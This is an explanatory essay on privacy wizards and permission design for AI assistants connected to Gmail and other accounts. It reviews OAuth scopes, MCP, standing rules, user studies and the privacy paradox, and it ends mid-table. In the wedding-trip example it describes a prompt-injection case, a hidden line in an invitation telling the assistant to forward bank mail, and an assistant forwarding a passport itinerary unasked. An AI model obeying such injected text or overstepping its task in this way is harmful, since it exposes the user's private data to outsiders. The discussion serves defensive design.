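# Privacy wizards and permissions for AI assistants that act on personal accounts

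## Privacy wizards and the permissions an AI assistant needs

A privacy wizard asks a user a guided sequence of questions and turns the answers into privacy or permission settings. Fang and LeFevre (2010) proposed an early version in *Privacy Wizards for Social Networking Sites*. The average Facebook user had 130 friends and might want different groups of them to see her home address and her religious views, but she had to sort them all into lists by hand. The proposed wizard would ask her about a few friends and infer her settings for the rest.

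AI assistants raise a similar problem. An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model connected to tools that let it read from and act in a person's accounts. Someone who connects one to her email, calendar and social accounts has to decide what it may read, what it may do and when it must stop and ask. Few people will go through a long page of switches, so a short questionnaire at setup is an obvious thing to try.

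### From a question to a setting

A wizard asks the user some questions, uses the answers to infer what to do in cases it did not ask about, and writes the result into the settings, ideally after the user has seen and confirmed it. In Fang and LeFevre's notation, the user has a preference, pref(*i*, *f*), for every profile item *i* and every friend *f*, and the site enforces a corresponding setting, setting(*i*, *f*). Each is either allow or deny. The wizard has to fill in all the settings from a handful of known preferences.

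The simplest wizards give every user the same questions and turn each answer into a rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used such a form in an experiment with a simulated assistant. Participants set each of four categories to allow, ask or never: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The answers extend to new actions only through these categories, so someone who sets "delete" to never has decided on every future action that the system files under "delete".

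Other wizards use preset profiles. The designer prepares a few complete packages of settings, such as a cautious one and an open one, and the user's answers select one. This takes the least effort, but most of the resulting settings reflect the choices of the designer or of other users. People also tend to keep an option because it is already selected (the default effect), so they may accept a badly chosen package at the confirmation screen.

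Fang and LeFevre's wizard uses a learning algorithm to choose its questions. The user answers whether she would share her date of birth with Alice Adams, then with Bob Baker, and her replies train a classifier. The classifier describes each friend by features such as age, gender and cluster of mutual acquaintances. For the next round, the wizard picks the friends whose predictions are least certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over the predicted probabilities of allow and deny, which is highest when the two are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The user can stop at any time, and the classifier's predictions then set the permissions for everyone she has not labelled. Researchers have tested such wizards on social networks, location sharing and phones, with results that depend a good deal on what they counted as success.

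Confirmation is the easiest step for designers to drop. The basic version of Fang and LeFevre's wizard never shows the user the rules it has inferred. They wanted to keep that version simple, so they built separate tools for advanced users to view and change the rules. That tradeoff is reasonable when a mistake exposes a birthday to a former classmate, but it is harder to defend for a program that can send mail.

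### How an assistant gets into an account

An AI assistant usually gets access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account with a limited key from the account provider instead of the user's password. At sign-in, the user sees a list of the permissions the program is requesting. Each permission, called a scope, covers a specific set of data and actions. The provider refuses any request outside the scopes the user has granted.

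Many assistants discover and call outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool is one operation, such as searching mail or creating a draft. According to Yan, the application that runs the assistant sends a server the request "tools/list", gets back the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, and later calls a tool with "tools/call". The language model picks the tool. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the design of any approval screen to the application. Yan also points out that no central authority checks that a tool's description fully covers its effects.

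Gmail makes a good concrete case because Google publishes its scopes. These are the ones that matter most to an assistant:

| Scope | What it permits | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.labels | See and edit labels | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.send | Send email | Sensitive |
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not message bodies | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | Read messages and settings | Restricted |
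| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, without permanent deletion that bypasses the trash | Restricted |
| mail.google.com | All of the above, plus permanent deletion | Restricted |

A program that holds only gmail.readonly can read mail but not send it, and one that holds only gmail.send can send mail but not read the inbox. Gmail's scopes also separate reading headers from reading bodies, and moving messages to the trash from deleting them permanently. The gmail.compose scope allows both drafting and sending, though that may be changing. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists two further scopes, gmail.drafts and gmail.drafts.create, among those that its drafting tool accepts, and their names suggest that they only allow a program to write drafts.

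None of the scopes in Google's table limits access to a particular correspondent or topic. The closest are the scopes for add-ons, small programs inside Gmail, which give access to mail only while the add-on is running. An assistant with gmail.readonly can pass the identifier of any message to the reading tool that Google documents, and the drafting tool accepts any valid address in its "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields. In its setup guide, Google suggests the test question "What did Ariel say in her last email about our marketing plan?" and explains that the assistant answers it by searching for mail from Ariel. Only that search limits the assistant to Ariel's mail, because the permission covers the whole mailbox.

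The classes in the right-hand column are also a poor guide to harm. Google reserves "restricted" for scopes that give wide access to user data, so permission to send email to anyone in the user's name is in a less strict class than permission to read email headers.

The match between scopes and tools can also change over time. Google's *Gmail API release notes* date the developer preview of its Gmail MCP server to 22 April 2026. The announcement mentioned reading email, creating drafts and labelling messages. One version of Google's setup guide fits that description. It lists nine tools, none of which can send a message, yet it tells people to request gmail.compose, which covers sending. A longer version lists thirty tools, including send_message, reply, forward and trash_thread, and adds gmail.modify to the scopes. Anyone who accepted gmail.compose for help with drafts in the nine-tool version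 had therefore already agreed to sending. Security researchers call this over-permissioning, which means granting access to data or actions that the task does not need. Guidance on the Model Context Protocol site asks applications to request only the scopes necessary for their intended operations, but this helps only to the extent that the provider offers narrow enough scopes.

### Who decides, and when

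The OAuth screen is an install-time permission, which the user decides on once, before the assistant has done anything. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that install-time permissions presume someone knows in advance what the program will need, whereas an assistant works out its steps as it goes. They still think such permissions are suitable for connecting accounts.

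A standing rule is also a decision made in advance, but it covers a class of actions inside the account, which the user can choose to allow, be asked about or forbid. A program has to apply the rule, and Yan built one that sits between the assistant and the MCP server. When the tool list arrives, the program uses a language model to sort each tool by its consequences. On every later call, it looks up the user's rule and forwards the call, blocks it or asks the user. If several rules apply, it follows the strictest, and if the sorting is doubtful, it asks the user.

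A runtime prompt is a request for approval that appears when the assistant is about to act. Phones largely use this approach, which is tolerable there because an app asks for only a few things. But Wu and colleagues note that an assistant may need many pieces of data for a single request. So many prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate and approve them by habit or switch them off. Google now issues some of these prompts from its own servers before actions such as sending an email or trashing a file, subject to user and administrator policies. Applications that cannot display the prompts can use a reduced service with only the tools and results that normally work without them.

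The remaining option is model review, in which a language model decides whether an action can proceed or needs the user's approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents tended towards two extremes, either prompting users frequently or relying on model review that users could barely see or control.

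These arrangements can be combined. Sending one email may require a scope that covers sending, a standing rule that does not forbid it, approval from a reviewing model and a click from the user. A setup wizard normally writes only the standing rules, and their effect depends on the other layers.

### An inbox, some invitations and a trip

Suppose a person connects an assistant to her Gmail, her calendar and a travel site, and asks it to tidy her inbox, answer the invitations in it, and arrange a trip to a wedding. At setup, she answers four questions about whether the assistant may spend money, send messages, delete things and read private information. She chooses "ask" for spending, because she wants to see prices first. She chooses "allow" for sending, because approving every "yes, I'll be there" would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. She chooses "never" for deleting, and "allow"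 for reading private information, because the assistant has to read her mail to tidy it.

These answers are sensible, but each leaves something open. Google distinguishes moving a message to the trash from deleting it permanently. Her "never" might forbid both, which would limit tidying to labels and archiving, or it might forbid only permanent deletion. Her "allow" for sending covers forwarding her full itinerary, including her passport number, to the other guests as well as replying to the bride. Forwarding the itinerary unasked would be overreach, an action or data access beyond the task the user assigned, but her rule would have allowed it.

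The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the sending rule is so blunt. It holds that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Her passport number may properly go from her to an airline but not to a fellow guest, and a rule about "sending" cannot distinguish between the two.

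Someone else could also steer the assistant through prompt injection, which is text in an email, page or file that an assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. One of the invitations might contain a line, invisible to her, directing the assistant to forward her recent bank mail to an outside address. Google's setup guide warns that hidden instructions in email can let an attacker "modify, steal, or delete your data". With reading and sending both set to allow, her standing rules would not stop the assistant from forwarding the mail.

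### When a permission counts as informed

Her four answers count as informed permission only if she understands what each setting allows, each answer matches what she would choose in the cases it will govern, and each answer binds the assistant when those cases arise.

Understanding is the easiest to check. It can be tested by showing a user a list of actions, such as trashing a newsletter or accepting a calendar invitation, and asking which ones her settings allow. Finishing the form, feeling in control while filling it in, and being willing to agree are all much weaker evidence that she understands the settings. Google advises developers that users more readily grant limited and clearly described scopes, but this doesn't show that the users who agreed understood what gmail.compose covers.

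For the match between settings and choices, Fang and LeFevre supply a measure. They define accuracy as the share of item–friend pairs on which the setting agrees with the preference:

accuracy = |{(*i*, *f*) : pref(*i*, *f*) = setting(*i*, *f*)}| / (|*I*| × |*F*|)

Here *I* is the set of profile items and *F* the set of friends. The formula also applies to assistants if actions replace the pairs, but it works less well for two reasons. First, both sets exist on a social network when the wizard runs, so a researcher can ask about every pair and count the errors, whereas the actions of the wedding trip do not exist yet when she answers the four questions. Second, the formula gives every error the same weight, so a wrongly blocked reply counts as much as a wrongly forwarded bank statement. It is also hard to find out what she "would choose", because people report concern about privacy that their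 behaviour often does not match, a gap known as the privacy paradox.

How reliably a setting limits the assistant depends on what enforces it. Michael and Roesner's classification of enforcement runs from systems that rely on the agent to comply, through checks by another AI model, to checks by ordinary code and decisions by the user. An OAuth scope is a reliable limit because the provider rejects any call outside it, whatever the language model has concluded. A standing rule is only as reliable as the program that sorts actions into categories. Yan's program labels a tool from its description, not from the details of a particular call, so it can recognise that a tool sends mail but not that a message is going to a stranger. An "Ask" setting only requires the assistant to stop, and what happens next depends on how carefully the user reads the prompt.

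A setting can do well on one count and badly on another. A user could understand gmail.readonly perfectly, and Google would enforce it, but she might never have chosen to let a program that is booking flights read her doctor's emails. If she types "don't read anything from my doctor" into the chat, she has stated her preference exactly, but unless another program checks each call against that sentence, the emails stay unread only if the model complies.

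## Trials of wizards for social networks, location sharing and phones

To test whether a wizard's settings match what people would choose, a researcher has to find out their choices separately from the settings. Fang and LeFevre did this in 2010. Most later trials measured something easier, such as whether people kept the settings a wizard suggested or said they liked them. The default effect can inflate such measures, so a high score can greatly overstate how well the settings match what people would choose.

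### Predicting settings from a few labelled friends

Fang and LeFevre's wizard handles one profile item at a time, such as date of birth. Before it asks the user anything, it sorts the user's friends into communities based only on who is friends with whom. It finds communities with many links inside them and few between them, then splits each one repeatedly, down to single people. It keeps every level, so one friend can belong to a large community of colleagues and to a small team within it. Membership in each community becomes a yes-or-no feature for the classifier.

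The wizard uses uncertainty sampling, which means it next asks about the friends whose labels are least certain. A friend with a 50% chance of "allow" has an entropy of 1 bit and a friend with a 90% chance has about 0.47 bits, so the wizard asks about the first. When the user stops, the wizard trains a second classifier, a decision tree, on all her labels and uses it to label the remaining friends.

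Fang and LeFevre recruited 45 Facebook users, most of them colleagues, to provide test data. Participants said whether they would share each of seven items, including their home address, photos and political views, with all, some or none of their friends. Whenever they answered "some", they went through their entire friend list and answered yes or no for each person. Thirty participants did this for at least one item, which produced 64 complete sets of answers. The researchers then ran the wizard on the stored answers.

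After participants labelled 25 friends, the settings were more than 90% accurate on average. Participants had 219 friends on average, so this was much less work than labelling everyone. But the 25 labels covered only one item, and the 30 people who wanted to share selectively had about two items each to share this way. They would have had to answer around 50 questions, unless their labels for one item helped with the next.

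Fang and LeFevre compared the wizard with two simpler methods. One asked about friends at random and trained the same kind of decision tree. The other, which they called brute force, gave every friend the user's most common answer and let her correct the exceptions one by one. They scored each method by its average accuracy over every possible stopping point, from no labels to a fully labelled friend list. The wizard scored 0.94, random questions 0.92 and brute force 0.88. All three methods reach perfect accuracy once the user has labelled everyone, which narrows the gaps between the averages, so the differences after only a few labels may be larger.

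The wizard helped most when a user's preferences were divided. For users who would treat 30% to 50% of their friends differently from the rest, the wizard scored 0.92 and brute force 0.80. For those who would make exceptions for fewer than 10%, the scores were 0.95 and 0.94, and a single default would have worked almost as well.

Nearly all of the wizard's predictive power came from the communities. It scored 0.94 with communities alone and slightly less, 0.92, when it also used profile details and online activities. With only profile details such as age, gender and education, it scored 0.87, no better than brute force. People seem to choose privacy settings by social circle, so a wizard that has data on those circles needs to ask few questions.

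The wizard was less accurate for new friends, whom the researchers simulated by setting aside a random 30% of each person's friends and training it on the others. Its average score for these friends was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for applying the default. Real new friends could be even harder to predict, because someone who changes jobs gains a whole new community, and the wizard can't learn her preferences for it from her old labels.

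The participants gave their answers before any wizard had suggested anything, so the default effect can't have inflated these results. But because Fang and LeFevre ran the comparison on stored answers, it shows only how well a wizard could predict, not whether people would finish 25 questions or understand the resulting settings.

### A 98.4% accuracy that counts unchanged suggestions

Aldhafferi, Watson and Sajeev (2013), in *A Smart Wizard System Suitable for Use with Internet Mobile Devices*, reported a much higher figure from a much larger trial. They first asked 185 volunteers to rate the sensitivity of 23 items of personal information, such as name, phone number and favourite film, and used the average ratings to build high, medium and low privacy profiles. Then 439 students and academic staff tried the wizard. Users could take a profile's default settings or answer questions about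 what to show and hide. The wizard then displayed its suggested settings, which users could change before saving.

The researchers calculated accuracy for each user as

accuracy = (*X* × 100) / *Y*

where *X* is the number of items the user left unchanged and *Y* is the total number of items. The average was 98.4%. With 23 items, that means the average user changed about 0.4 of an item, or that roughly four changes came from every ten people.

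This formula doesn't account for what the user wanted. Someone who pressed "save" without reading the 23 suggestions scores 100%, the same as someone who studied them all and agreed with each one. People who answered the detailed questions saw suggestions based on their answers, so their agreement is not very informative either. The researchers could have separated good advice from the default effect by giving some people deliberately different suggestions and checking whether they changed more of them. They did acknowledge that fatigue could have affected the figure, since a tired participant is likely to leave the suggestions unchanged.

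The detailed results suggest that many people took whole packages. Favourite book, television show, music and film were each visible for exactly 93.6% of users, and the four percentages also matched when men and women were counted separately. Only 4.5% of men hid their names, compared with 88.5% of women. When 205 participants later reported what they hid on their existing accounts, the difference was far smaller, at 36% of men and 51% of women. The researchers had averaged the ratings separately for men and women, and their published screens include a "female" profile, so the presets may have produced much of the gap.

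Aldhafferi and colleagues also wrote that the wizard could save time and made users more aware of what they were sharing. They reported no timings and no test of what users knew about their settings, and had no control group using the ordinary settings page. Their conclusion calls the 98% a "satisfaction rating", although the formula only counts edits. These claims may well be true, since a short form is probably quicker than a long one, but the trial gives no evidence for them.

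### What people hid in the wizard and on their own accounts

The second part of the survey asked those 205 people which items they worried about others misusing and which they already hid. Some of the answers differ sharply from the choices in the wizard:

| Item | Hid it in the wizard (439 people) | Worried about misuse (205 people) | Said they already hid it (205 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 95.9% | 61.5% | 52.2% |
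| Phone number | 97.7% | 74.6% | 72.7% |
| Pictures | 100% | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Name | 21.2% | 51.2% | 41.5% |
| Comments and posts | 0.9% | 32.2% | 28.8% |

The rise in hidden email addresses from 52% to 96% in the first row is weak evidence that the wizard succeeded, because the two figures come from different groups of people. Men made up 80% of the first group and only 64% of the second. The wizard also only simulated the settings, so hiding something had no real consequences. On a real account, someone who hides all her pictures loses one of the main reasons for having the account. None of the 439 users chose to show pictures, which is unlikely to reflect how people want to use a social network. The wizard also did not consistently lead to more privacy, since almost everyone left comments and posts visible in it, while 29% of the second group said they hid theirs.

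The worry and hiding columns don't show whether the people who worried about an item were the same people who hid it. The table therefore can't tell us how many people worried about their email address without hiding it, which would be a small example of the privacy paradox. Of the 205 respondents, 126 (61%) worried about their email address and 107 (52%) hid it. Subtracting one figure from the other gives the right answer, 19 people (9%), only if everyone who hid their address was also worried about it. If the two groups overlapped as little as possible, the number was 98 (48%).

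Aldhafferi and colleagues concluded that most users who were concerned about an item hid it. Their table supports this for phone numbers, where 153 people were concerned and 149 hid the number, so at least 97 must have done both. For email addresses, the table shows only that at least 28 of the 126 concerned users hid theirs. To settle the question, the researchers would have needed to report each person's answers on both concern and hiding.

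### Approval of advice that ignored the answers

Minkus and Memon (2014), in *Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy*, included the kind of comparison that the 98.4% figure lacks. Their tool, MyPrivacy, asked seven questions about the user's age, ethnicity, concern about privacy and tendency to be anxious. It then found the 18 most similar people among 382 earlier respondents who were not dissatisfied with their own Facebook settings, and recommended the average of those 18 people's settings.

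The researchers randomly assigned 199 people to one of two versions of the tool. In one, 102 people received recommendations based on their answers. In the other, 97 people answered the same questions but were all shown the most popular settings, regardless of their answers. The two versions looked identical, and both presented their advice as personalised.

Of the people who received real personalisation, 84% called the settings appropriate for them, compared with 73% of those whose answers the tool had ignored. With about 100 people in each group, this 11-point gap is close to what chance could produce. The popular settings presumably suited many people, so not all of the 73% approved just because they were told the settings were personalised. Still, a designer who tested only the version that ignored people's answers could have reported that almost three-quarters of users approved of their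 "personalised" settings.

About 59% of users with personalisation said they were likely to apply the settings, compared with 47% of those without it. Minkus and Memon did not check whether users went on to apply them.

### Two wizards for sharing a location

A wizard can influence what people choose even when it has no boxes ticked in advance. *Privacy Manipulation and Acclimation in a Location Sharing Application* (Wilson, Cranshaw and colleagues, 2013) reports a three-week trial in which two groups got different wizards. It enrolled 37 people, nearly all of them students, and 33 finished. On their own phones, participants used Locaccino, an app that shares the phone's location with chosen Facebook friends but shares nothing until the user creates a rule.

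One group, of 17 people, built each rule by picking the friends it covered and then adding any limits on time and place. The other group, of 16, used a wizard based on preset profiles, which the researchers had derived from patterns in earlier data on 27 people. This group answered only two questions: which friends could see the user's location all the time, and which could see it only when she was at work. After setup, both groups had the same screen for changing their rules.

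Every evening, participants reviewed up to 20 invented requests for their location. Each request paired a place where the participant had been with a friend she had named, and showed whether her rules would have revealed the location. She marked whether she was satisfied with the outcome, or reported that the app had the place wrong. This is more realistic than a questionnaire about imaginary situations, but the bar for satisfaction was low because the researchers had told participants that "satisfied" meant "not bothered".

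Over the three weeks, the profile group's rules granted 51% of requests and the other group's rules granted 36% (p = 0.04). Satisfaction was almost identical, at 81% and 82%. The samples were small, and in week-by-week comparisons the difference in sharing was statistically significant only in the second week.

The two groups also edited their rules differently. People in the profile group mostly added friends to an existing rule, nearly always one that shared their location at all times and places. People in the other group mostly wrote new rules for five or fewer friends, with various limits. Neither group made many changes, with a median of one per person. By the third week only five people changed anything, even though they were all reviewing the results every evening.

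The profile wizard may have helped people share as much as they wanted, while the other group may have shared too little because they found rules tedious to write. Participants in both groups marked some refusals as unsatisfactory, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, people may have got used to the settings they started with. Satisfaction in the profile group rose from 70% in the first week to 86% in the third, which could reflect either better rules or lower standards. Wilson and colleagues thought acclimation played a part, and warned designers that simplifying the first choice could have lasting effects on how much disclosure people accept.

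The researchers connected their result to earlier evidence that people tend to keep default privacy settings. Their result extends that evidence, because both wizards required participants to make active choices. Satisfaction scores did not differ clearly between two quite different levels of sharing, which is a problem for anyone using them to evaluate a wizard. The researchers also noted that profiles could probably be designed to have the opposite effect.

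### Recommendations for phone permissions

Setting the permissions for all the apps on a phone takes well over a hundred decisions, according to *It's Automatic*, a Carnegie Mellon University press release (Spice, 2016). In *Follow My Recommendations*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) tested a wizard for this task in a field study with 72 people on their own Android phones. Participants adopted 78.7% of its recommendations and later changed only 5.1% of those settings, even though daily reminders encouraged them to review their settings.

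This is better evidence than the 98.4% figure. The settings were real, so a wrong one could break an app or let it keep collecting data, and participants had several days to notice. But the small number of reversals doesn't prove that the settings were right, as the location study shows.

*To Deny, or Not to Deny*, a draft from January 2016, explains the method. It reports on 51 people and has slightly different results. For training data, the researchers collected the settings of 84 Android users after a week of daily reminders about what their apps were accessing. They grouped these users into seven profiles by the kinds of app, permission and purpose they had allowed or denied. A new user answered up to five yes-or-no questions, which the wizard selected based on the apps on her phone. The wizard used her answers to assign her to a profile, then listed the permissions it recommended denying.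 She could accept or reject the whole list, or switch individual apps back to "allow".

The profiles were very uneven in size. One permissive profile contained 67 of the 84 people, another contained two people who denied almost everything, and the remaining 15 people were spread over five profiles. The sample was also unusual, since the software required phones that their owners had modified to gain full control of the system. Seventy-eight of the participants were men, and the median age was 23.

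The default effect may even have influenced the training data. Android allowed permission requests unless the user intervened, and 81% of the settings in the data were "allow". The researchers tried to exclude settings that people had never thought about by keeping only those for apps that the user had opened or had explicitly allowed or denied. But opening an app is weak evidence that the user agrees to everything it can access. A wizard that learns from settings people left unchanged without considering them will pass the old defaults on to new users as if they were preferences.

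In the draft's trial, 29 people used the wizard and 22 had only the permission manager and the reminders. Thirteen of the wizard users received no recommendations, mostly because their answers or their apps left no permissions for it to recommend denying. The other 16 received 167 recommendations and accepted 123 (73.7%). Seven people accepted every recommendation. Five of them said the recommendations matched their preferences, and five said they trusted the assistant (participants could give both reasons). Only the first reason is evidence of a good match. People who refused a recommendation usually said it would have restricted or broken a feature of the app.

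The benefit looks smaller when compared with the control group. People who received recommendations changed more settings than the control group, but the wizard had recommended changes only to people whose answers suggested they wanted more privacy, so they might have changed more settings anyway. According to the draft's introduction, users of the wizard were more comfortable with their settings, but the results section reports no significant difference in comfort at the end of the study.

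Evidence on time and awareness is limited here too. One participant said the wizard did in one click what would have taken "10-20 clicks through menus". Seventeen said the list of apps shown with each question made them more aware of how apps used permissions, and 23 said the same about the figures on how often apps accessed data. These remarks from people who had just used the tool are encouraging, but the draft reports neither a comparison of completion times nor a test of what participants knew afterwards.

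Later work suggests that learning from other users is useful. Smullen, Feng and Zhang (2020) found that machine learning could capture people's preferences about phone permissions more accurately and with less effort from them. General questions may be enough to sort people into groups. *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (2022), an analysis of existing data from fitness users, found that a small set of questions about general privacy preferences distinguished users better than a complex set about fitness. This makes a short wizard more feasible, though a user may still disagree with her group about the setting that matters most to her.

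### Suggesting a setting or applying it

A wizard can recommend a privacy setting or apply it automatically. Namara, Sloan and Knijnenburg (2022) compared these options in an experiment with 406 people, reported in *The Effectiveness of Adaptation Methods in Improving User Engagement and Privacy Protection*. They built an imitation of Facebook called FriendBook, with 13 privacy features such as removing a tag, blocking a person and hiding profile information. Participants played Alex Doe, a job seeker whose potential employers might look at the profile, and spent an average of five minutes tidying the profile.

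In the automation condition, FriendBook applied the stricter setting itself and left a message with an "Undo" button. In the suggestion condition, a cartoon dinosaur proposed the change and the participant clicked "Ok" or "Rather Not". A third condition only highlighted the relevant buttons in yellow, and a fourth gave no help. The researchers measured engagement, the share of features that participants used or whose changes they explicitly accepted, and protection, the share that ended up on the stricter setting.

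| Version | Engagement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 39% | 39% |
| Highlighting | 40% | 40% |
| Suggestion | 68% | 68% |
| Automation | 41% | 98% |

Automation clearly protected participants best, but mostly because they left its changes in place without responding. The difference between 98% and 41% is the 57% of features where FriendBook changed the setting and the participant neither confirmed nor undid the change. Explicit rejections were rare wherever participants could make them, at around 2%. Aldhafferi and colleagues' users changed the suggestions they were given at a similar rate. Both low rates are ambiguous because some participants presumably approved of the settings, and others may not have noticed them or cared enough to click.

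Suggestions did more to involve people. They are also the better option if a permission has to be informed, because the user at least sees the proposed change and responds to it, though a click on "Ok" is weak evidence that she understood the setting. When the researchers dropped five suggestions that people in an earlier study had found awkward, such as blocking someone or deleting a post, engagement fell to 48%, but this was the only version that participants rated as significantly more helpful and useful than no help at all.

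"Protection" in this experiment means only a stricter setting. Namara and colleagues did not ask participants what they wanted for each feature. The scenario gave everyone a reason to be cautious, and a list of good practices that stayed on the screen reinforced it. They acknowledged that people might have behaved differently with their own profiles. People are less likely to tolerate an automatic change that blocks a real friend.

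### A fixed list and a setting that decides the outcome

In all of these trials, the researchers could list what the settings would govern. Fang and LeFevre's trial covered seven profile items and a list of friends, Aldhafferi and colleagues' covered 23 items, and FriendBook's covered 13 features. The phone study covered six groups of permissions for the apps on each phone. Locaccino's rules could involve any place or time, but they always determined whether a particular friend could see the user's location.

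Participants also knew who would receive their data. A participant could picture Bob Baker seeing her birthday, or a weather app reading her location. Applying a setting required no further judgement. If she denied Bob her date of birth, the site would not show it to him.

In the phone study, the first group of Android users denied 25% of permissions when the purpose was targeted advertising and 10% when it was a social network service. But Android offered a single switch for each app and permission, whatever the purpose. The wizard could mention a purpose when it explained a recommendation, but it could not allow one purpose and block another. One participant was unhappy that Snapchat used his contacts for tracking, but said he would probably let the app read them anyway because he wanted the feature that needed them.

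Permission to send email leaves much more open than permission to read contacts, as the forwarded itinerary in the wedding example illustrates.

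## What people say about privacy and what they then choose

A wizard treats a person's answers as evidence of what she would choose later. The privacy paradox, the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their behaviour, is a long-standing reason to doubt this. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, traces the name to 2007, but researchers had noticed the gap several years earlier.

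### Concerned people who gave their data away

In an experiment from 2000, Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt had people shop online with a chatbot that asked many personal questions without good reason. Participants also had to sign an agreement allowing an anonymous organisation to buy their data. According to Solove, most participants revealed enough in a single session for a fairly detailed profile, including many who had said they were concerned about privacy. The researchers had expected the more concerned participants to reveal less.

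Later studies found the same pattern outside the laboratory. In Acquisti and Grossklags (2005), 87.5% of respondents who were highly concerned about companies collecting their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card with their real details. Strahilevitz and Kugler asked about Gmail, which at the time scanned the content of messages. Respondents rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything for a service without it, and the median amount they would pay was $15 a year.

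Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2012) let people buy a DVD from one of two nearly identical online shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Three-quarters of participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection, and nearly all of them chose the cheaper shop. That could be a sensible trade for someone who values a euro more than her date of birth, but Cofone (2026) notes in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that participants showed no preference for the shop that asked for less even when the prices were equal.

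The way a screen presents options also affects what people choose. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) reports on MIT undergraduates choosing a digital wallet for a Bitcoin project. Small incentives were enough to get students to give up private data. Reassuring but irrelevant text made them less likely to avoid surveillance, whatever preferences they had stated. According to Stanford News (2017), 3,108 students took part, and the order of the four wallets on the sign-up page seemed to drive many of their choices. This kind of influence is usually called choice architecture, a term that appears in the title of the paper's latest version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026). In a privacy wizard, putting "allow" first or adding a comforting sentence about encryption could change people's answers without changing their views.

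### What each explanation implies for a wizard

Some commentators think that people's actions show what they really want and that their stated concern about privacy is mostly talk. If so, a wizard that takes answers at face value will be too strict, and a designer would do better to infer permissions from past behaviour. The wallet experiment makes such inference look risky, because a choice that depends on the order of a list is not a very stable sign of what someone wants.

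Others think that people mean what they say, but that biases distort what they do. The bias most often blamed is present bias, which means giving too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. It leads people to choose convenience now over avoiding a possible harm years later. On this view, the answers someone gives calmly at setup are better evidence of what she wants than her hurried clicks, and a wizard should hold her to them.

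Cofone tested this explanation against an alternative, uncertainty. People who expect to give in to temptation have a reason to commit themselves in advance, while people who don't know what will happen to their data have a reason to keep their options open. In his online field experiment, which put a price on both commitment and flexibility, participants favoured flexibility. He concludes that people disclose data mainly because they cannot judge the risk. One weakness of this test is that people who don't notice their own present bias would also see no reason to commit themselves. If Cofone is right, users' answers to a wizard are provisional, so the wizard should explain what each permission leads to and make the standing rules easy to change.

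Solove argues that the surveys and experiments are consistent, because the surveys measure general attitudes while the experiments measure decisions about specific data in a specific context. Someone can value privacy highly and still see little risk in telling a DVD shop her birthday. I find this the most useful reply for wizard design, since it rules out deriving settings from questions like "How much do you care about privacy?"

 

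Solove also argues that better questions are of limited help. To manage their own privacy, people would have to judge how thousands of organisations will combine data over many years. Nobody can do that, so he thinks resignation is a rational response. He wants the law to regulate how organisations use data instead of giving people more choices.

A more practical explanation is that people lack information or usable controls. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Nearly all were concerned about privacy, but those who knew the platform's policy on training models with their conversations were more likely to take protective action. Zou works for a company, Profound. The result is a correlation, and people who have already decided to protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy.

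People don't always act on what they know. Solove cites a 2019 study by Barth and colleagues in which people with technical backgrounds would not spend time or money protecting their data when they downloaded apps. Believing that the controls work may also matter. *From Framework to Practice* (2026), a study of young people who use voice assistants, reports that they knew where the settings were but felt less able to prevent unwanted recording. A wizard can supply missing information, but it won't help much if people doubt that their answers have any effect.

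### A real but weak relationship

Pooling many studies makes the privacy paradox look smaller. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh et al., 2017) combined 166 studies with 75,269 participants from 34 countries. Privacy concern did not predict whether people used social networks, but people who were more concerned shared less information and did more to protect themselves.

Yu and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in a later meta-analysis. They found no significant direct effect of concern on disclosure and took this as confirmation of the paradox. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, objected that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. Yu and colleagues had also left out the indirect effect, in which concern changes what people intend to disclose and the intention changes what they do. The overall correlation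 between concern and disclosure in Yu and colleagues' table was small but significant, at *r* = −0.063.

Dienlin and Sun suggested treating any correlation between −0.05 and 0.05 as practically zero. The confidence interval from Baruh and colleagues, −0.18 to −0.07, is entirely outside that range, which counts against the privacy paradox. The interval from Yu and colleagues, −0.12 to about −0.01, overlaps the range, so it is inconclusive.

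Even the figures that count against the paradox are of little use to a wizard designer. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for in another. At the strong end of the interval this is 0.18², so general concern accounts for about 3% of the differences in how much people share. Concern about a particular item might predict better, but Aldhafferi and colleagues' totals for email addresses could not show whether the people who worried were the ones who hid theirs.

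### Settings that people had never seen

People who leave a permissive setting alone may not know it exists, so their inaction doesn't necessarily show indifference to privacy. *Navigating Social Media Privacy* (Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 541 people about nine common settings on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn, TikTok and Snapchat. Participants each answered questions about one platform they used. They saw a screenshot of each setting and said whether they had seen it before, then learned the default and said whether they wanted it to be more or less private. Finally, they spent about two minutes looking for each of several settings in the app.

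| Response | For at least one setting | For more than one |
|---|---|---|
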